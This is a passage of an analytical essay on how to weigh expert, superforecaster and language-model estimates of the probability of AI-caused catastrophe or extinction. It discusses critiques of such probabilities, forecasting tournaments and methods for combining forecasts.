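|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk deserves attention | 2 | 18% | 64% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
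| The risk is above 10% | 1.3 | 13% | 24% | 54% | 81% |
| One particular account is right | 1.05 | 10% | 12% | 15% | 18% |

Starting every claim at 10% makes it easy to compare the strength of the evidence. But a consistent reader would start higher on the claim that the risk deserves attention, since any risk above 10% deserves it. Four sources would take that reader from 30% to 87%. People also need less confidence to act on this claim. Someone who would investigate a danger with a one-in-three chance of being serious would need only three sources, even starting at 10%.

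Public estimates bear more directly on the 10% claim, but fewer people have given them, and several of those people work together. Five colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent sources. If each of them says that the risk is above 10%, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 2, the reader's confidence in the claim rises from 10% to 26%. On three of the four wordings in the researcher surveys, most respondents gave figures below 10%, which is evidence against the claim.

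Some experts' estimates already take other people's opinions into account. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* reports that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%, yet he told the BBC that 10% was reasonable. The lower figure may allow for the views of colleagues who are less worried. If so, a reader who averages it with those colleagues' estimates counts their doubts twice. It would be better to average what each expert thought before hearing from the others.

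### Are the probabilities too poorly grounded to use?

Some critics reject this calculation from the outset. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a justified figure for the risk of extinction from AI, and that governments should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses. They say a government that acts on a forecaster's probability has to be able to explain that figure to the public, and the figure may be only a guess.

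They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as an insurer does when it prices a policy from the accident records of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no similar cases. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

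Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a huge one should occur. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record isn't enough reason to trust it, because a record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the first was better would take something like a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, and about a trillion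 under the Brier score, another common measure.

The logarithmic score also sets no limit on the penalty for underestimating an event that happens, and the penalty is infinite for anyone who gave the event no chance. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and that combining many estimates does not remove a bias that everyone shares.

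Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a hunch whose authority comes from his reputation, and that combining such figures turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

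The calculation can account for these objections. If an expert's warning is baseless, its likelihood ratio is 1, and any number of such warnings should leave the reader's confidence unchanged. If industry employees are poor judges, the ratio might be 1.1, and four sources would take a reader from 10% to 14%. But the ratio can exceed 1 even if the expert has no sound method. A nurse who says that a patient "doesn't look right" may be unable to justify any percentage, but a doctor should still check on the patient if nurses make such remarks more often before a collapse than at other times.

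Nobody has tested how often experts warn about extinction when there is no danger, so a ratio of 2 is also a guess, and the same objection applies to it. The 64% and 24% in the table above follow from two sets of assumptions, and neither should be quoted as a finding.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made political experts accountable by having them forecast a well-defined event with a deadline, then checking what happened, but that doesn't work well when the event is the death of everyone. One alternative is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts about the smaller losses, and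 the results may help in judging the forecasts about the larger ones.

Harford also doubts that an accurate probability would be much help. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may well have been right, but the company had not thought about whether that power would come from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, two people who both put the risk of extinction at 10% may want completely different laws if one fears a sudden takeover and the other a slow loss of control.

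A related problem, raised in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out human efforts to reduce it. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable simply to sell them. One expert's 5% estimate may assume that governments act and another's that they don't, in which case averaging the two makes little sense.

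Recht (2026) says in *The Doom Franchise* that many predictions of superintelligence are "design documents, not forecasts", because they repeat what AI companies are trying to build. If he is right, hundreds of employees who expect superintelligence soon may be describing the same few plans. Those plans are good evidence that companies with enormous budgets will try to build it, but poor evidence about whether it would kill anyone.

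Defenders of the numbers reply that people can't avoid estimating the risk. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can say how large the risk is, it's hard to see how the two men can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also use rough figures. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, they remarked that an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%.

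Others argue that policy doesn't depend on a precise figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who acts for all of humanity and weighs faster economic growth against the chance of extinction. With a realistic dislike of risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to build the technology if some risk always remained. The planner might still build it if people's welfare could grow without limit, because the potential gains might then outweigh the loss.

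Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of reasoning makes bad estimates more dangerous. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. The first figure might seem to justify halting AI development, while the second might justify a research programme. We can't tell from any forecaster's record which estimate is closer to the truth. They prefer policies that would be useful across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

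Narayanan and Kapoor's argument most weakens the claim that the risk is above 10%, because that claim needs a number. It also weakens any calculation that depends on the difference between 1% and 0.01%. It does little to weaken the claim that the risk deserves attention. They disagree with the extinction statement, but they praise it for being "admirably blunt" and for not giving a figure.

### Counting experts or checking their arguments

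A reader who can follow the arguments may see no point in counting the people who accept them. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and says that any number of experts with the same biases is a poor substitute for evidence. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* cites the signatories to support its case, but it still mostly recommends looking at what each side argues.

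In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes his attempt to answer that question. He had worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. In 2026 another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new institute for AI safety. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he should be, and he began to read.

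He pictures the debate in layers, with the objections that occur to people at once at the bottom, the standard replies to them in the next layer, and so on. When he discussed the subject with Yudkowsky in January 2025, nearly all his arguments came from the bottom layer. One of his main arguments was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

Gowers took other people's concern as a reason to examine the arguments, and using it this way requires the fewest independent sources. But his reading doesn't necessarily add another source, because he warns that even his own thoughts are probably standard ones that many others have had. A reader who becomes worried after working through the canonical arguments shouldn't count that worry as independent confirmation of the experts' view, because the two are correlated.

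The experts' agreement can still be useful to a reader who has assessed their shared evidence herself. In Dietrich and List's model, a reader who is as good as the experts at judging that evidence, and finds it convincing, should raise her confidence from 10% to 18%. If she then learns that about 80% of a large group of experts also find it convincing, she should raise it to 25%, because she can now be confident that she didn't misread the evidence.

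If she had found it unconvincing, she would still end up at 25% under the model. Her own reading would be one opinion against hundreds, and she would have no reason to trust it more than theirs. She would have one if she had found a specific flaw the experts overlooked, or knew something they didn't. She can test this by looking for replies to her objection. If it belongs to Gowers's bottom layer and has a well-known answer, she has not yet found a reason to discount the experts, but if the people who know the arguments best have no good answer to it, she may have found one.

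## How much should the superforecasters' disagreement count?

Superforecasters are the best-known doubters of the experts' figures. They have excellent forecasting records, and some of them have spent months reading the arguments for concern and trying to respond to them. Their most recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed this panel of AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public since June 2025.

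In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
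| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives median forecasts of a catastrophe only for experts, but it compares experts, superforecasters and the public on a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance of happening by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters clearly don't think AI is harmless, but a catastrophe would have to kill about 800 million people, and the forecasters disagreed about whether events would go that far. Some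 expected earlier disasters to lead to protective laws.

Superforecasters have also come to see AI as more important. In summer 2025, their most common view was that AI would be the technology of the decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by the panel's eighth survey, their most common view was that AI would be the technology of the century.

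### The tournament of 2022

The institute first compared the two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts, explained them in writing, and argued with each other in teams. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

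These were the medians for AI, where extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts on the 2026 panel gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 5% chance. The tournament's AI experts had given it 12% and the superforecasters 2.13%, so in relative terms the panel's figure was about equally close to both. The panel's figure was lower than the earlier experts' even though AI had improved enormously between the two studies. This probably has a lot to do with whom the institute recruited. The tournament's experts had unusually close ties to effective altruism, where concern about AI is common. About 42% of them had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared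 with 9% of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the gap on extinction from AI was only slightly larger than the gap on extinction from nuclear war. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. For nuclear war, the relevant experts gave 0.55% and the superforecasters 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4. Individuals who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks.

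This pattern suggests that much of the disagreement has little to do with AI. People who choose to study a danger may take it more seriously than others do, or superforecasters may give very low figures for any disaster without precedent. Either tendency could produce an eightfold gap even if both groups understood AI equally well.

Few participants changed their minds during four months of paid debate. This is only weak evidence that neither side had a decisive argument the other had never heard, because the debate was a poor test. Participants recalled hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suspects that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including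 human extinction from AI.

The medians also don't show how much people differed within each group. One reader of the announcement noticed that the superforecasters' median on total extinction risk had a narrow 95% confidence interval, with an upper limit only about twice the lower. Another pointed out that such an interval describes uncertainty about the median. It can be narrow even when some members give figures hundreds of times higher than others, as long as enough give answers near the middle.

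Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, has given a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, provided that no other catastrophe prevents people from building such AI. The team has ties to effective altruism, so its members may have absorbed the same arguments as the concerned experts, but their estimate still shows that people with good forecasting records can put the risk well above 1%.

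### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, which is further evidence that some experts hold views much like the superforecasters'.

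The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the world population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic put the probability at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. The institute had picked people because they disagreed, so these figures show how far apart informed people can remain but are little evidence of where most experts or superforecasters stand.

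Neither group moved much towards the other. The exact definition of catastrophe could not explain their disagreement. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave 1% and the concerned group 32%.

The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question about a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently expected AI to become a serious danger eventually but doubted that it would destroy humanity within 77 years.

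The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides together. One of the best short-term cruxes would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20, averaged over the possible answers. Probability theory helps explain why it is hard to do better. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and some warning sign by 2030 a 10% chance. If the sign appears, a consistent sceptic can't raise their estimate of catastrophe above 1.2%, because 10% of anything higher would exceed the original 0.12%. Only an event that the sceptic considered less than 0.6% likely could raise their estimate to 20%.

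Near-term events will therefore settle the disagreement only if they greatly surprise one side. That seems unlikely, because the most and least worried forecasters in the earlier tournament largely agreed about 45 shorter-term indicators. Someone who waits until 2030 to see which group was right may learn very little about the risk of extinction.

### The superforecasters as judges

Superforecasters have as much in common with each other as the concerned experts do. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and the rest on a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment. Researchers who want superforecasters usually recruit them from the company's list, so two studies may well include some of the same people.

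No one has measured how strongly the superforecasters' errors about AI risk are correlated. If the correlation were 0.39, the average Cooke found in panels of specialists, the tournament's 89 superforecasters would be worth about 2.5 independent judges. The same correlation would make the 80 experts worth about 2.5 as well, so neither group deserves extra weight for its size.

Superforecasters' most important shared habit is to start from base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. To forecast whether a president will lose office, a superforecaster first looks at how often presidents have lost office, then adjusts for the details of the case. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years without dying out, which implies a chance of natural extinction of well under 0.1% per century. A forecaster who starts from that rate needs strong reasons to reach a 10% chance of extinction,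 whereas one who starts from what happens when a more capable species meets a less capable one would begin at 10% or higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that extinction from AI has no close precedent. The superforecasters could therefore all start from the same misleading comparison. One commenter on the tournament thought the two camps disagreed mainly about whether to trust such outside comparisons or detailed reasoning about AI, and much less about when advanced AI would arrive.

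A low estimate is weak evidence if most superforecasters would give one even when the risk was high. Suppose that 85% of them would put the chance of extinction below 1% if a careful reading of the evidence supported a low risk, and 60% would do so if it supported a risk above 10%. Each low estimate would then divide the odds on the higher risk by 1.4. In the last section's example, four sources of concern raised a reader's confidence that the risk is above 10% from 10% to 24%. Low estimates equivalent to 2.5 independent ones would reduce that confidence to 12%. If superforecasters were much more sensitive to the evidence, so that the 85% and 60% became 90% and 30%, the same estimates would reduce it to 2%.

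Superforecasters' record on short-term questions is evidence of skill. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that they put the chance of a US interest-rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while financial markets put it in the low 90s, and the cut happened. Good Judgment sells their forecasts and so chose a flattering example, but it also cites a randomised trial in which teams of forecasters outperformed individuals.

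Someone who forecasts US interest rates soon finds out if their method is bad, because the central bank normally decides on rates eight times a year. Forecasters get no such feedback on extinction. Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, has doubted that even good forecasters can predict much about events many years away. The concerned experts get no better feedback on extinction, and most of them have never had their forecasts scored on any subject.

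### Who foresaw the progress in AI?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Several concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Another question asked when AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

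| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would probably get all four wrong. Counting them as a single result gives a ratio of about 2.8 to 1.

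The experts also expected faster change in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Perhaps the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did, or perhaps experts in many fields expect their own technology to advance quickly and the AI experts happened to be in the field where it did.

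Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still no more accurate than continuing the trend.

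The pattern for AI has continued since then. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI systems to need until the end of the year to reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take people three hours, but the systems reached that level in April.

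AI experts did better in Todd's comparison but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well by taking what these leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it to take between six and 18 months. Many of these leaders are also among the concerned experts, and those who are have a good recent record on at least part of their argument.

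In a newer example from Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September. Alexander writes that the same forecasting techniques work well in nearly every other field.

Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Todd and most others predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output, and they were right. This counts in the sceptics' favour, because extinction would require AI to have large effects on the world, not just score well on tests.

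### From progress to extinction

The institute found that the correlations between the tournament forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It could not directly test whether people who have been right about AI progress are also more likely to be right about AI extinction.

Because those accuracy scores also covered questions about hydrogen, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, they are a weak test of whether people who understood AI progress were more worried about AI. They do show that neither side was better at forecasting in general, as far as 38 questions can measure that.

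A different measure did favour the sceptics. People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is studying whether this skill is an early sign of accuracy in forecasts that will take decades to check. A simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, and this assumption works best for those whose views are common in the group. In that case, the measure would identify the people with typical views, who may not be the most accurate.

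Errors about progress still matter because the risk estimates depend on it. On the 2026 panel, the experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 rose from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress. If the superforecasters assumed slow progress when they gave 0.38% for extinction, adjusting for rapid progress by the same factor of five would give 1.9%. This probably overcorrects, since some superforecasters already allowed for rapid progress. Even the adjusted figure would be below the 3% that the experts gave in 2022, before they had updated for the same surprise.

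The thousand-year forecasts support the same conclusion. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought AI might well do terrible harm eventually. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, some of the danger they placed in later centuries should move into this one. How much depends on whether people also learn to control AI sooner, and we can't learn that from the sceptics' record of predicting benchmark results.

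More evidence will arrive in 2030. One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts' nine times higher probability would be strong evidence for their view of AI progress, but only indirect evidence for their view of extinction risk.

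### Forecasts by language models

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts by a third group, language models, on a dashboard called the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard takes the median forecast of the four eligible models that score highest on a general measure of capability. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

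On 10 September the models' median forecast of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

There is good evidence that AI systems can forecast. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its main forecasting test. Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. A separate competition on the forecasting site Metaculus used fresh human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26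 points per question, a margin easily within chance. The humans had won by 20 points a year earlier.

The models' forecasting skill doesn't make them an independent source on AI risk. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Newer models may rely less on such figures, but a model that searches for the risk of an AI catastrophe will find published estimates by the experts and superforecasters whose disagreement it is supposed to help resolve.

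The models' forecasts are also very close to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose medians were 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same three dates. An outsider who knew those medians could have predicted the models' answers fairly well, so by Barnett's test the models' answers add little to the experts'. The similarity could be a coincidence, and the models did not just copy the institute's newest human figures of 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

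A larger study tested models without web access. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who had answered the same question.

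Because language models learn from much of the same text, their close agreement is less remarkable than it would be among 241 people who had each studied the question, and it more likely reflects a shared origin. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training that shapes a model's character.

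Two findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same best guess but a higher maximum risk. The more capable models may have better information about what AI can do, or they may have learned more of the literature on AI risk. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give similar answers. If they did, there would be a much stronger case for treating them as a separate source.

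Even then, four models from two companies would count as fewer than four independent judges, and as only about 1.8 if their errors were as correlated as those of the models in Kohli's study. They also share the human forecasters' main weakness, since Alexander says AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress too. And when the institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts (what will happen if something else does) than on ordinary ones. This matters here because the risk from AI depends on several such conditions.

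### Combining the two groups

A reader who trusts both groups to some degree may want a single figure. The simplest method is to average their probabilities. If the superforecasters' figure is p₁, the experts' is p₂, and the superforecasters get a weight of w between 0 and 1, then

combined probability = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds and then converts the result back into a probability:

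log of the combined odds = w × log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] + (1 − w) × log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

For the tournament's medians on extinction, 0.38% and 3%, equal weights give 1.7% by the first method and 1.1% by the second. The choice matters far more for the adversarial collaboration, whose two groups gave 0.12% and 20%:

| Weight on superforecasters or sceptics | Tournament, averaging probabilities | Tournament, averaging log-odds | Collaboration, averaging probabilities | Collaboration, averaging log-odds |
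|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0% | 0.64% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

Combining the tournament's figures always gives a result between 0.6% and 2.4%. Combining the collaboration's figures can give anything from 0.45% to 15%, a 33-fold range, even though neither group's views have changed. With equal weights, switching from one method to the other changes the result by a factor of six.

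The methods give different results because averaging log-odds gives much more weight to differences between very small probabilities. Suppose the sceptics had given 0.0012%, a hundredth of their actual figure. The average of the probabilities would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the average of the log-odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. Anyone who averages log-odds must therefore believe that forecasters can tell a risk of one in 800 from a risk of one in 80,000, and as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, no realistic forecasting record could show that they can.

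Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness. With equal weights, the average of two estimates is always at least half the higher one, however good the reasons for the lower one are. A group could therefore raise the result by exaggerating its estimate.

The better method depends on what the reader means by the weights. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the concerned group has judged the evidence correctly and a 50% chance that the sceptics have, she should average the probabilities, since that follows from the rules of probability. If she thinks both groups are partly right and have made errors of similar size in opposite directions, averaging the log-odds is more reasonable.

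Giving the experts and the superforecasters equal weight is hard to improve on. The experts were better at predicting AI progress, which is a reason to give them more weight, but the way the institute recruited them is a reason to give them less. The two groups had nearly the same overall accuracy and count as a similar number of independent judges.

Adding the language models as a third group would also give the experts extra weight. For a catastrophe by 2100, the tournament's medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts average to 7.1%, or to 5.2% by log-odds. Including the models' 12.3% with equal weight raises these figures to 8.8% and 6.9%. If the models' forecasts mostly repeated what experts had written, that increase would come from counting the experts twice.

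Both kinds of average always lie between the two groups' estimates, which makes sense if the groups interpreted the same evidence differently. If they had started from the same estimate and then seen entirely separate evidence, a reader should combine that evidence by multiplying the groups' odds together and dividing by the odds they started from. For example, if both groups in the tournament had started at 0.1%, each would have seen evidence that raised its estimate, and the combined estimate would be 10.5%, higher than either group's own. If they had started at 10%, the evidence would have lowered both estimates, and the combined estimate would be 0.1%. But the tournament's participants spent months reading each other's explanations, and most of what they knew about AI was public, so an average suits their situation better.
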